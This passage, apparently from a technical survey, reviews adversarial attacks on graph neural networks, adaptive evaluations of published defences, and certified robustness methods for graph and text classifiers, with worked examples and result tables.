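| CiteSeer, 80% | 12.5 | 14.9 | 41.0 | 27.9 |
| Cora, 50% | 5.2 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Cora, 80% | 13.8 | 21.5 | 29.3 | 17.0 |

Well-chosen labels usually protected better than three times as many random ones, but they made little difference against direct attacks on CiteSeer. On PolBlogs, Miller and colleagues found that StratDegree made attacks easier, cutting the number of flips needed to bring half the targets close to misclassification from about 42 to less than one. Both methods also seem to need a graph in which some nodes have far more links than others. In simulated graphs with more even degrees, they helped only when the attacker accepted a low success rate. They can also reduce accuracy. On the clean PolBlogs graph, the F1 score fell from 0.952 to 0.939 with StratDegree and 0.911 with GreedyCover.

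Combining these methods with GCN-Jaccard slightly increased the budget an attacker needed. When combined with a low-rank graph, they usually did worse than labelling nodes at random. Miller and colleagues suggested that well-connected nodes already dominate the strong patterns a low-rank graph keeps, so labelling them adds little.

They also tested an attacker who knew how the defender had chosen the labels. This version of Nettack avoided any flip that would change the training set, and it was no more effective than the original. This is a mild test because it only removes options from the attacker and doesn't search for flips that exploit the choice of labels.

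### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Most of the evidence for these defences came from non-adaptive attacks. Researchers typically attacked an undefended GCN, then ran the defended model on the altered graph. Such an attack can waste much of its budget on links that the defence removes. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, avoids those links.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and chose seven to attack before running any experiments. They picked mostly highly cited defences and covered every main approach except adversarial training, for which poisoning attacks require a lot of computation. Three of the four researchers had helped to develop one of the seven, the Soft Median.

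The tests also included RGCN and GRAND, besides the five defences above. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to the entries with the highest variance. GRAND randomly blanks out the features of whole nodes during training, averages features over neighbourhoods of several sizes, and trains the model to make the same predictions whichever nodes are blanked out.

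Each defence needed its own changes to the attack:

| Defence | Difficulty for the attacker | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | Links between papers with no shared words disappear | Consider only links that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Gradients through the decomposition are unstable | Estimate how much of each new link will survive |
| RGCN | Calculations become unstable when the attack differentiates through training | Increase one small constant during the search |
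| Pro-GNN | Flips may work only for one random starting point | Attack several models with different starting points, leave out the rank penalty and begin from a successful attack on a GCN |
| GNNGuard | The similarity threshold hides the gradients of dropped links | Apply the threshold at a point where those gradients survive |
| GRAND | Random blanking makes gradients noisy | Repeat the same random choices and begin from an attack on Pro-GNN |
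| Soft-Median-GDC | Absent links have no gradient | Measure every node's distance from the median, including nodes with no link to the target |

Mujkanovic and colleagues used these simplifications only to search for harmful flips, then tested the flips on the complete defence. For whole-graph attacks, they used projected gradient descent against fixed models, and Metattack and Meta-PGD against models that are retrained. They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with losses based on the classification margin.

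For single targets, they added a brute-force attack that tries every edge flip at the target or its neighbours on the defended model and keeps the most harmful one. It uses no gradients, so a defence can't block it by making them useless. It was often the strongest single-target attack, but it was too slow to run on Soft-Median-GDC.

The first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to develop, and the one on SVD-GCN took three days.

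### How SVD-GCN lets a false link through

A made-up graph of 14 papers shows where SVD-GCN fails. A famous paper h is linked to nine papers that have no other links. The target t is linked only to a, and another obscure paper w is linked only to z. The star around h gives two patterns of strength 3 (the square root of nine), and each separate pair gives two patterns of strength 1. If the defence keeps the two strongest patterns (r = 2), it reproduces the star exactly and erases the links t–a and w–z.

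Now suppose the attacker links t to w, which is plausible because Nettack tends to choose neighbours with few links. The papers a, t, w and z become a chain whose strongest patterns have strength 1.62. This is still below 3, so the defence erases the whole chain, including the false link, and the attack has no effect.

If the attacker links t to h instead, the new link joins the star and becomes part of the strongest patterns. The defence then keeps the false link t–h at a strength of 1.10, slightly more than an ordinary link, but reduces the genuine link t–a to 0.12.

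Mujkanovic and colleagues found such links with a simple estimate. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the r strongest patterns of the original graph. Its diagonal entry P(i,i) lies between 0 and 1 and indicates how well those patterns can represent a change involving node i. Each possible flip gets the weight

W(i,j) = (P(i,i) + P(j,j)) / 2

and the attack approximates the cleaned graph as

(A + E)ᵣ ≈ Aᵣ + E ∘ W

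where E holds the changes to A and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. In the example, P(h,h) is 1 and the diagonal entries for t and w are 0. The link t–h therefore gets a weight of 0.5 and t–w gets 0. The value for t–h is less than half its true strength, but the estimate still identifies the right link. It also gives usable gradients, because the attacker never has to differentiate through the decomposition.

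The strongest attacks on the real graphs followed the same pattern and connected nodes with very many links. Entezari and colleagues had tried their own adaptive attack, which could make fractional changes throughout the matrix, but it did less damage than these attacks, which could only flip whole edges.

### How much robustness was left

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the defences on CiteSeer and on a graph they call Cora-ML, whose 2,485 papers and 5,069 links match the graph that other studies call Cora. Many of the defences did poorly with their published settings, so the researchers tuned each one to resist their attacks. They tuned the GCN in the same way.

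They summarised robustness across attack budgets as an area. For whole-graph attacks, they measured the area between the model's accuracy curve and that of an MLP baseline, which ignores the links, up to the budget at which the curves meet and the MLP becomes the better choice. For attacks on single targets, they measured the area under the curve showing how many targets the model still labels correctly as the budget grows.

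Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with non-adaptive ones. Under whole-graph attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in certain settings, though less than their developers had reported. GRAND's advantage also depended on the graph, as it did better on CiteSeer than on Cora-ML.

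SVD-GCN did worst. Changing 2% of Cora-ML's edges, about 100 links, pushed its accuracy below 24%, less than half of what Kipf and Welling's MLP baseline achieved on Cora despite training on fewer labels.

The comparison with the GCN may even make the defences look more robust than they are. An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and this bound may be looser for the defences, because researchers had spent years improving attacks on GCNs but had only just begun designing attacks for them. Proving that a defence withstands every attack within a budget requires a certificate.

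The flips also cast doubt on the assumptions behind the defences. Attacks that got past GCN-Jaccard linked papers of different classes about as often as attacks on an ordinary GCN did, so sharing a word is a poor sign that two papers are in the same class. Attacks on GNNGuard linked papers with very similar words and relied more on deleting links, which a filter for suspicious links can't restore. Some effective attacks on an ordinary GCN changed the strong patterns of the adjacency matrix, although SVD-GCN relies on attacks mainly affecting the weak ones.

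Mujkanovic and colleagues ran one experiment on the much larger ogbn-arxiv graph, using a version of GCN-Jaccard for numerical features. The defence gave some protection against a non-adaptive attack but did slightly worse than an undefended GCN against an adaptive one. They used only one random seed.

### Reusing the altered graphs as a test

Flips designed for one defence often harm another. Mujkanovic and colleagues took the strongest whole-graph attacks designed for each of eight models (the seven defences and the GCN) and tried them on all the others. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model did it the most damage, but some attacks designed for other models came close. Flips designed for Pro-GNN transferred especially well. When the attacked model was retrained, combining them with flips designed for RGCN did nearly as much damage as the strongest transferred attack in every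 case.

They published the altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. If any of the graphs removes a defence's advantage over an undefended GCN, the defence isn't robust, and nobody needs to spend days designing a special attack to show it. Passing the test proves much less, since SVD-GCN would partly pass if the graphs made specifically for it were left out.

### Two newer defences

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, delete links according to an estimate of how hard the graph makes the classes to learn:

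GKC = 2·yᵀH⁻¹y / N

H measures the similarity between nodes after averaging over their neighbours, and N is the number of nodes. The labels y come from automatically grouping similar nodes, so the method needs no real labels. For a simplified two-layer GNN, Jia and colleagues proved that the test error is, with high probability, at most the square root of GKC plus a term that shrinks as the graph grows. KCES scores each link by how much GKC changes when that link is removed, then deletes the links with the highest scores.

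When Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, KCES reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 84.0% on the clean graph. Under the same attack, the undefended GCN reached 53.1%, SVD-GCN 61.9%, Pro-GNN 63.4%, GNNGuard 70.8% and GCN-Jaccard 75.3%.

The proof does not fully justify deleting high-scoring links, because the score is the absolute size of the change in GKC. A useful link whose removal would make learning harder can also score highly. Jia and colleagues did find that Metattack increased the number of high-scoring links, and that deleting those links helped more than deleting random ones. But for PubMed, they chose to delete 75% of the links when they examined the scores. They didn't include an MLP baseline, which would show how much the remaining links contribute to accuracy.

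Jia and colleagues attacked each graph before applying the defences, and they report no adaptive attack on KCES. One seems feasible, because anyone with the graph and the features can calculate the scores and look for harmful links that score low. GCN-Jaccard came second in this test, yet Mujkanovic and colleagues quickly broke it, so a good result here may not mean that a defence would withstand an adaptive attack.

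*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits each node's features into three vectors and, for each vector, ignores neighbours whose similarity to the node is unusually low or high for that neighbourhood. It also learns a sphere around each class and can leave a node unlabelled if it falls outside all of them. The model is designed to work both on homophilous graphs and on graphs where linked nodes mostly differ in class. On Texas, a small graph of the latter kind, it reached 64.9% accuracy after a min-max attack changed 5% of the edges, compared with 45.7% for a GCN.

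On PubMed, SimPGCN, an older defence that adds links between nodes with similar features, did better than GJDNet once the attack changed 10% or more of the edges. With 25% of edges changed, SimPGCN scored 77.1% and GJDNet 68.0%.

Cui and colleagues tested GJDNet against min-max, Nettack and random changes, and they too report no adaptive attack. Their min-max attack was also mild. Changing 5% of Cora's edges lowered the GCN's accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas Xu and colleagues' version had raised the error of a retrained GCN from about 18% to 31%. With 25% changed, the GCN still reached 73.9%, while Jia and colleagues' GCN reached only 60.7% under an attack of the same name and budget on a Cora graph of the same size. GJDNet's lead of about four points over the GCN in the 25% test is weak evidence of robustness, because the two undefended GCNs differed by 13 points.

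## From 2019: proofs that no small change of edges can alter a prediction

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction. A defence that has survived every known attack has no such guarantee, because someone may design a better attack, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did for most of the defences they tested.

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose an attack makes a classifier mislabel a paper with four edge flips, and a certificate rules out every attack with up to two. The smallest successful attack then needs three or four flips. A paper without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof method may be too weak to show it.

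A certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same, but the prediction may be wrong. For example, if a classifier gave every node the same label, all its predictions could be certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. The MLP, which edge flips cannot affect, is again the baseline. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, treat any certified accuracy below the MLP's as trivial.

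### A random walk that an attacker can steer

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, gave the first certificates for edge changes. They chose a model that uses links in a simple way. A neural network first scores each node for every class from that node's features alone. The final score of a node v is then a weighted average of all the nodes' scores. The weight of node u is its personalised PageRank, π(v,u). This is the share of time a random walker spends at u if it follows a random link with probability α (0.85 in the experiments) and otherwise jumps back to v. The margin between v's class y and a rival class c is

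m(v) = Σᵤ π(v,u) · [H(u,y) − H(u,c)]

where H holds the scores from the neural network. Edge flips change only the weights π, so the attacker's task is to steer the walker towards nodes that favour c.

Bojchevski and Günnemann solved this with policy iteration, a standard method for planning a series of decisions. The walker collects a reward at each node u, equal to H(u,c) − H(u,y). The method then works as follows:

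1. Start with any permitted set of flips.
2. For each node, calculate the total reward x that a walker starting there can expect to collect before its next jump.
3. Compare each possible link from i to j with the links i has now. Adding it helps the attacker if x(j) is above the average x of the nodes that i links to, and removing it helps if x(j) is below that average. At each node, choose the most helpful flips that the budget allows.
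4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the choice of flips stops changing.

The method provably finds the worst permitted graph. If the margin is still positive there, the node gets a certificate. If the margin is negative, the edge flips that produce that graph are a successful attack, so the method leaves no node undecided. With 10,000 links under the attacker's control, it took a few iterations and a few seconds.

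The method needs a separate budget for each node, which limits how many of the links starting there can change. A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. For that case, Bojchevski and Günnemann calculated a lower bound on the worst margin. A positive bound still proves the node is safe, but a negative one may be inconclusive.

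On Cora-ML and CiteSeer, the method certified many more nodes when the attacker could only remove links than when he could also add them. Nodes were more likely to be certified if most of the papers within two links shared their class. Lowering α, which keeps the walker closer to its starting point, also increased the number of certified nodes and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Training the model on its worst-case margins raised the share of certified nodes by up to about 13%.

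The budgets protected papers with few links. Each paper's budget was its number of links minus 11, plus a setting for the attack's strength. At a strength of 5, for example, the attacker could not change any link that starts at a paper with six links or fewer.

Other researchers have extended this approach of analysing how a particular model works. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) lets added and deleted links count differently towards the limit on changes. In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) gave exact answers for message-passing networks that take the sum, maximum or mean over neighbours. These three options do not include the GCN's sum, which is weighted by node degree. They tested their method on fraud data from Amazon and Yelp.

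### Voting over randomly altered graphs

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the model. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, were the first to apply it to GNNs. They make many copies of the graph, flip entries of the adjacency matrix at random in each copy, and run the same trained GNN on all of them. A node's final prediction is the class that the GNN assigns to it in the most copies.

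Randomly flipping edges in the original graph and in one altered by an adversarial flip produces many of the same copies, but with different probabilities. If the GNN predicts one class on a large enough majority of the original's copies, that class must also be the most common prediction on the altered graph's copies, however the GNN works.

In an example task with two classes, every entry flips with probability 0.2, and the classifier assigns 95% of the copies to the top class. The attacker adds one link. In copies of the original graph, that link is absent with probability 0.8 and present with probability 0.2. In copies of the altered graph, these probabilities are reversed. All other entries have the same probabilities in both cases.

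A copy without the link is therefore four times as likely to come from the original graph as from the altered one, and the reverse holds for a copy with the link. These factors are likelihood ratios. In the worst case, the 5% of copies not assigned to the top class all contain the added link, so their share grows to 4 × 5% = 20% when the graph is altered. The top class still gets at least 80% of copies, so the prediction is certified against one flip.

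With two adversarial flips, there are three kinds of copy:

| Attacked entries that have their original value | Share of copies of the original graph | Share of copies of the altered graph | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

In the worst case, as many of the lost copies as possible are in the bottom row, where they become 16 times as common. That row has room for 4% of the copies, which grow to 64%. The remaining 1% is in the middle row and stays at 1%. The top class could therefore lose 65% of the copies and is guaranteed only 35%, so it gets no certificate for two flips. To get one, it would have needed to win about 97% of the copies of the original graph.

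The same reasoning works for any number of flips. With r flips there are r + 1 kinds of copy, whatever the size of the graph, so the calculation is fast. Running the GNN takes most of the time. Bojchevski and colleagues estimated the winning share from a million copies, which took less than 25 minutes for all of Cora-ML's test nodes.

Smoothing has limitations of its own. The certificate covers the voting classifier, not the GCN inside it. Because it is based on a sample of copies, it holds only with a set probability (99% in these experiments). And because the method does not use any information about how the GNN works, it has to allow for the worst model that could have produced the same votes.

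### Separate rates for adding and deleting links

A flip probability of 0.2 is too high for a real citation network. Papers in Cora-ML have fewer than six links on average, and each would gain about 560 false ones. Even at 0.01, each would gain about 28. But lowering the probability weakens the certificates. At 0.01, the likelihood ratio for a single flip is 99, so the classifier would have to assign the top class to about 99.5% of the copies to certify a prediction against even one flip.

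Bojchevski and colleagues therefore used two rates, p₊ for adding an absent link and p₋ for deleting an existing one. In one experiment on Cora-ML, they set p₊ to 0.00002 and p₋ to 0.4, so each copy gained about 79 false links and lost about 3,200 of its 7,981 real ones. They called this approach sparsity-aware because it accounts for how few links a real graph has.

They tested separate rates on the words in Cora-ML's papers, where the same problem arises. With a single rate of 0.1, the average certificate covered about two added words or two deleted ones. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, it covered 3.4 added words or 10.0 deleted ones.

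### Why added links are harder to certify

The two rates also make certificates for additions much harder to get than certificates for deletions. With rates of 0.00002 and 0.4, if an attacker deletes one real link, the share of copies missing that link rises from 40% to practically 100%. The copies that the top class loses can therefore become at most 2.5 times as common, so winning just over 80% of the copies is enough for a certificate.

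If the attacker adds a link instead, that link appears in 60% of the copies of the altered graph but in only one in 50,000 copies of the original, so the GNN's votes on the original copies contain almost no information about how it reacts to the link. Copies that the top class loses can be 30,000 times as common for the altered graph, so the proof works only if the top class loses no more than 16 in a million copies of the original.

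Deleting more links makes additions easier to certify, because random deletion also removes the attacker's links. If p₋ is 0.8 and p₊ is zero, one false link survives in only 20% of the copies. At least one of two survives in 36%, and at least one of three in 49%. Three added links is therefore the limit. At this deletion rate, a paper with five real links also keeps only one of them on average.

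Bojchevski and colleagues gave a more direct reason for the difference: a few added links easily change the prediction for a typical paper. Some certificates are therefore missing because the GNN is vulnerable, and better proofs wouldn't supply them.

They also pointed out that certificates for deletions can help against an attacker who has already added links. In that case, the clean graph is the observed graph with a few links deleted. If the prediction on the observed graph has a certificate for that many deletions, the model must make the same prediction on the clean graph. This lets a defender check afterwards that an attack did not change the prediction, but it does not guarantee in advance that an attack will fail.

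### How many flips the certificates cover

*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) used this smoothing method to compare models. The table gives the average number of added or deleted links that a certificate covers (the certified radius), counting only nodes that the smoothed model labels correctly. The accuracy figures are for the model without smoothing. The Soft Medoid is closely related to the Soft Median, and a lower temperature T makes it stricter.

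| Model | Added links, Cora-ML | Deleted links, Cora-ML | Accuracy, Cora-ML | Added links, CiteSeer | Deleted links, CiteSeer | Accuracy, CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% | 0.16 | 5.48 | 71.0% |
| SVD-GCN | 0.11 | 3.14 | 77.2% | 0.00 | 3.25 | 63.9% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.02 | 5.43 | 77.5% | 0.06 | 5.57 | 71.1% |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 5.03 | 79.3% | 0.12 | 5.44 | 71.9% |
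| Soft Medoid, T = 1 | 0.66 | 5.70 | 82.3% | 0.45 | 5.77 | 71.1% |
| Soft Medoid, T = 0.2 | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0% | 0.89 | 6.32 | 70.2% |

An average of 0.25 means that at least three quarters of the papers the GCN labels correctly have no certificate against even one added link. Three of the older defences do worse than the undefended GCN on additions, the change most attacks rely on. The Soft Medoid does better, and at T = 1 its accuracy is no lower than the GCN's. At T = 0.2, it loses about five points of accuracy on Cora-ML and is certified against an average of 0.89 added links, still less than one.

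These figures apply to clean graphs. The evolutionary attack *EvA* can alter a graph so that fewer of its nodes qualify for certificates.

Certificates against many added links need a higher p₊, and accuracy falls quickly as p₊ rises. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *AuditVotes* that it drops below 50% when p₊ is 0.1. In their test on CiteSeer with up to 20 added links, ordinary smoothing had a clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of 14.7%, worse than random guessing among six classes. The model may have given nearly every paper the same label, which no attack could change.

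AuditVotes cleans each random copy before passing it to the GNN. One version removes links between papers with dissimilar features and adds links between similar ones. AuditVotes then discards low-confidence votes, and Lai and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds after this filtering. Certified accuracy on CiteSeer rose to 72.6%, with less than 1% more computing time.

The improvement is large, but much of it may come from relying less on the graph. Links rebuilt from features add little information to those features, and edge flips can't affect features. For comparison, Gosch and colleagues trained an MLP on 30% of CiteSeer's labels and reached 70.4%. The two groups used different training data, so the gap of about two points only roughly indicates how much the links contribute.

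### Certificates for text

Smoothing works in much the same way for text. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) randomly replace words with synonyms, classify many versions of the text and take a vote. The method needs only the model's outputs, so they could apply it to BERT, a large language model of the time, on film and product reviews. *CERT-ED* (2024) instead deletes words or parts of words at random. Its certificates cover a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements.

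*CluCERT* (2025) extends certificates to newer language models. Its proof considers a text of n words that the method rebuilds from s randomly chosen ones. If an attacker has changed d words, the chance that at least one of them is among the s is

Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. If the s words include none of the changed ones, the original and altered texts give the same rebuilt text and therefore the same vote. The share of votes for a class can change by at most Δ. With 100 words and 10 chosen, Δ is 10% for one changed word and 42% for five. The argument is the same as for an added link that random deletion removes from most copies.

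*SAFER*, however, covers any number of word replacements, provided that each new word comes from a fixed list of synonyms, while a graph certificate covers only a few edge flips, but between any two nodes. The noise also does less damage to text, because a review with some synonyms swapped is still readable, whereas links added at random mostly join unrelated papers.

### Certificates against poisoning

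The certificates described so far apply to evasion. A proof against poisoning must also cover training. Recent methods do this by splitting the data, an idea that Levine and Feizi (2021) developed for images.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, divide a graph's links into groups using a hash function, which turns the names of a link's two nodes into a number. They train one classifier per group and have them vote. Adding or deleting a link changes only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If 500 of 800 classifiers choose the winning class and 200 choose the runner-up, each changed link can reduce the lead of 300 by at most two. Therefore, no set of 149 changes can alter the prediction, and a 150th can at worst produce a tie. Unlike smoothing, this method involves no sampling, so the guarantee is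 certain. It also covers added nodes and changed features, but each added or altered node counts as one change for every link it has.

Gosch and colleagues found that simple splitting fails on sparse graphs. Dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 links among 800 groups leaves each group with about ten links between 2,810 papers, so a GNN trained on one group has hardly any neighbours to average over. With more than about 30 groups, the vote was less accurate than an MLP. By this standard, they judged the edge certificates of Li and colleagues to be vacuous. Using fewer groups doesn't solve the problem, because a vote among k groups can never be certified against more than k/2 changes.

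Their own method, ST-GPA, fills in the missing links. Within each group, it trains a GNN, adds links between papers that the GNN confidently places in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the result. The groups stay separate throughout, so each poisoned link still affects only one vote. With 800 groups, a certificate could cover at most 400 links, or 5% of Cora-ML's edges. This equals the usual budget for attacks on the whole graph, but a certificate would reach that limit only if the vote were nearly unanimous.

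ST-GPA also covers poisoned labels, alone or together with poisoned links. For labels, it works on graphs as large as ogbn-arxiv. For links, it requires too much computation at that size, and it depends on homophily because it adds links within predicted classes. The combined certificate needs a large graph. The smaller citation networks have so few labels and links that they allow only about ten groups, and hardly any predictions can be certified against even one poisoned label or link.

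Gosch and colleagues describe ST-GPA as the first effective certificate for GNN node classifiers against poisoned links and labels. Its advantage over a model that ignores links, such as an MLP, is still small. With edge splitting, ST-GPA's accuracy on clean data was about 76% in their comparison of three GNNs, while their MLP reached 74.0% on Cora-ML and 73.1% on PubMed. ST-GPA's certified accuracy can only fall from its clean-data level as the number of poisoned links grows.

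## From 2020: attackers who can only add nodes or send queries

Most of the attacks and certificates described so far assume an attacker can flip the edge between any two nodes, which few real attackers could do. Wang and colleagues raised this objection in 2018. On a social network, an attacker would have to log in to existing users' accounts to change their links, but anyone can register new accounts and link them to existing ones. Similarly, in a citation network, an attacker can't insert a reference into someone else's published paper but can write a new paper that cites it.

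A node injection attack adds new nodes without changing the existing nodes or the links between them. The attacker chooses the new nodes' features and links, within a budget that limits the number of new nodes and usually the number of links each may have. The attacker can't delete links, but this matters little against a GCN, since most attacks mainly add links.

### Fake papers with chosen words

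The attack by Wang and colleagues starts with new nodes that have no words and no links. Each step adds the link and the word with the largest gradients. To attack 100 Cora papers at once, they added about 68 fake papers (2.5% of the graph) with ten links each on average. The GCN's accuracy on the targets fell from 81% to 3%, or to 4% when they retrained it on the altered graph. Fake papers with random words and links lowered the accuracy only to 79%.

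This budget is large, at almost seven links per target when the average Cora paper has four. The number of links matters even when the number of added nodes is fixed. On CiteSeer, adding 1% fake papers with ten links each cut accuracy on the targets to 14%, and giving them 25 links each cut it to 6%. The attack was less effective against well-connected targets. In one CiteSeer run, the GCN still correctly labelled every target with more than 20 links.

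Because a fake node also has to look real, Wang and colleagues built a second version of the attack that trains a small network to tell fake features from real ones and penalises the attack when the network succeeds. On Cora, this disguise lowered a separate detector's F1 score from 0.67 to 0.47, and the attack still reduced accuracy on the targets to 9%.

The advantage of injection was greatest on Reddit, a graph of 232,965 nodes with continuous features. Changing links between existing nodes lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on single targets only from 98% to 95%, but adding fake nodes lowered it to 7%. Wang and colleagues attributed the difference to the continuous features, which make it easier for a fake node to pass unfamiliar values to its target.

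The four-paper example used earlier for Nettack shows how much the choice of features affects an attack. Paper t had a margin of 1, and linking it to v, whose words scored −3, lowered the margin to −0.35. Suppose the attacker instead links t to a new paper whose words score s. The linear GCN then gives t a margin of 0.785 + 0.340·s. A score of about −3.3 does as much harm as the link to v, and a score of −6 lowers the margin to −1.26. The attacker can choose s, within the limits of the features, instead of being restricted to the scores of existing papers.

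### Choosing where to attach the new nodes

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) injected nodes to poison a whole graph. Its attack, NIPA, chooses the new nodes' links and labels by Q-learning, which RL-S2V also uses. It sets the new nodes' features to averages of real nodes' features instead of tuning them.

*TDGIA* (2021) replaced this learning with a rule. It first attaches new nodes to existing ones whose position in the graph makes them vulnerable, then optimises the new nodes' features. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) used a variant, ATDGIA, that scores a node with d links by

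0.9/√(b·d) + 0.1/d

where b is the largest number of links a new node may have. If b is 20, a node with one link scores 0.30 and a node with 100 links scores 0.02. The rule therefore favours poorly connected nodes, for which one new neighbour makes up a large part of the average. The full score also favours nodes whose current label the model is less sure of.

### More harmful, but easier to filter out

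Chen and colleagues proved that injecting nodes can do at least as much harm as changing the existing graph's edges, on an equal or smaller budget. The proof assumes a linear GNN with fixed weights and an attacker who finds the best possible changes. Instead of adding an edge between u and v, the attacker links a new node w to both and sets w's features so that u's scores change exactly as they would with the direct edge. The attacker can then tune w's features to do more harm.

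However, the budgets in this comparison have different units. One is the number of new nodes and the other is the number of changes to existing edges or features, so adding a node with two links counts the same as one change to an existing edge or feature.

Tuning the features also makes the new node easier to detect. Chen and colleagues proved that, in this construction, tuning never makes w's features more similar to u's, and their similarity typically falls below that of two linked existing nodes. A defence that drops links between dissimilar nodes, such as GNNGuard, can therefore remove the injected links. Under further simplifying assumptions, including features that directly encode each node's class, Chen and colleagues proved that such a filter makes injection less harmful than the edge changes it imitates.

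They then changed the attack to avoid the filter. The new version maximises

L + λ·C

where L is the model's loss and C is the average similarity between each new node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. A larger λ makes the new nodes blend in better, at some cost in damage to undefended models.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 38 models, using a GCN as the surrogate. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best defence in each group. "Similarity filters" are defences like GNNGuard, and "combined defences" add adversarial training and rescale the vectors in each layer.

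| Attack on the whole test set | Similarity filters, Cora | Combined defences, Cora | Similarity filters, ogbn-arxiv | Combined defences, ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 87.3 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 85.7 | 64.5 | 71.0 |
| TDGIA with similarity term | 57.0 | 79.5 | 49.4 | 63.6 |
| ATDGIA with similarity term | 42.2 | 76.9 | 45.6 | 64.3 |
| Any (MLP baseline) | 61.8 | 61.8 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

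The best filter lost only about two points of accuracy on Cora against the ordinary TDGIA. When the attack included the similarity term, the filter's accuracy fell below the MLP's. The edge flips that Mujkanovic and colleagues later used against GNNGuard exploited the same weakness.

The combined defences remained much more accurate than the MLP in these tests, but not when the attack focused on selected targets. Under that attack, the best combined defence's accuracy on ogbn-arxiv fell from 72.1% to 39.5%.

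*JANUS* (2025) makes injected nodes look real by training a generative model to imitate the original data. It criticises earlier methods for preserving a few chosen properties of the graph or considering only a new node's surroundings. Other attacks inject nodes that carry written text, as *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) does against GNNs that use language models.

### Many very weak links

Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, proposed an injection attack that needs no surrogate, gradients or training. The attacker queries the model once to get the output scores Z of all the nodes, then links the new nodes to the existing ones with strengths

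Aᵥ = Δ·u₁vᵀ

- Aᵥ has a row for each existing node and a column for each new one.
- u₁ is the dominant eigenvector of ZZᵀ. It has one entry per existing node and captures the strongest pattern in the scores.
- v divides the strength among the new nodes, equally in the basic version.
- Δ sets the total strength.

The attack sets negative strengths to zero. In its basic form, the new nodes have no features of their own and only mix and pass on the features of the existing nodes they connect.

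On Cora, the attack had little effect on a linear GCN until it added a fairly large number of nodes. The GCN's accuracy was 86.9% before the attack. Adding 27 nodes (1%) lowered it by 0.7 points, compared with 2.2 for ATDGIA. Adding 135 nodes (5%) lowered it by 41.6 points, compared with 28.3 for ATDGIA. Random link strengths lowered it by 33.3 points at the same budget, so the eigenvector accounts for only about 8 points of the drop.

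Much of the damage probably comes from how the budget treats fractional links. The budget limits the sum of the *squared* strengths, so 100 links of strength 0.1 use as much of it as one whole link, although their strengths add up to 10. With 135 new nodes, the budget allows about 660 whole links. Spreading it evenly over all possible pairs instead gives every Cora paper new links with a combined strength of more than five, which outweighs the average paper's four existing links.

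A citation either exists or doesn't, so software for a citation network could reject fractional links. Kohli and Sikdar argue that many common implementations don't check for them. They also designed a version of the attack that uses whole links, tested it on predicting properties of entire molecules, and left improving it to future work. The node classification results are therefore better evidence of a software weakness than of what fake papers or accounts could do.

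GCN-Jaccard's filter also stopped most of the damage. When the new nodes copied the features of randomly chosen papers, the 5% attack lowered accuracy by 7.1 points with a similarity threshold of 0.01 and by 0.4 points with a threshold of 0.05. The stricter threshold lowered accuracy on the clean graph to 83.5%. With a low-rank filter like the one in SVD-GCN, accuracy still fell by about 35 points.

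### Learning from 50 queries

Other attackers can change links but know very little about the model. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) considers an attacker who controls the target node, knows its links and can see the model's class probabilities for it. The attacker doesn't know the model's weights and has no surrogate model.

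They treated this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which each trial reveals only the payoff of the option tried. The attack keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each possible flip at the target, all starting at 0, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random vector u with one entry per node and add a very small multiple of it to the numbers.
2. Make the flips with the highest numbers, up to the budget, and query the model.
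3. Calculate the target's classification margin from the probabilities.
4. If the margin is positive, move the numbers away from u. If it is negative, move them towards u. Then project them back to the permitted range and budget.

A larger margin produces a larger move. This is a very rough gradient estimate, but it takes only one query. A standard alternative that tests the possible flips one by one needs about two queries per node for each estimate, or over 5,000 on Cora.

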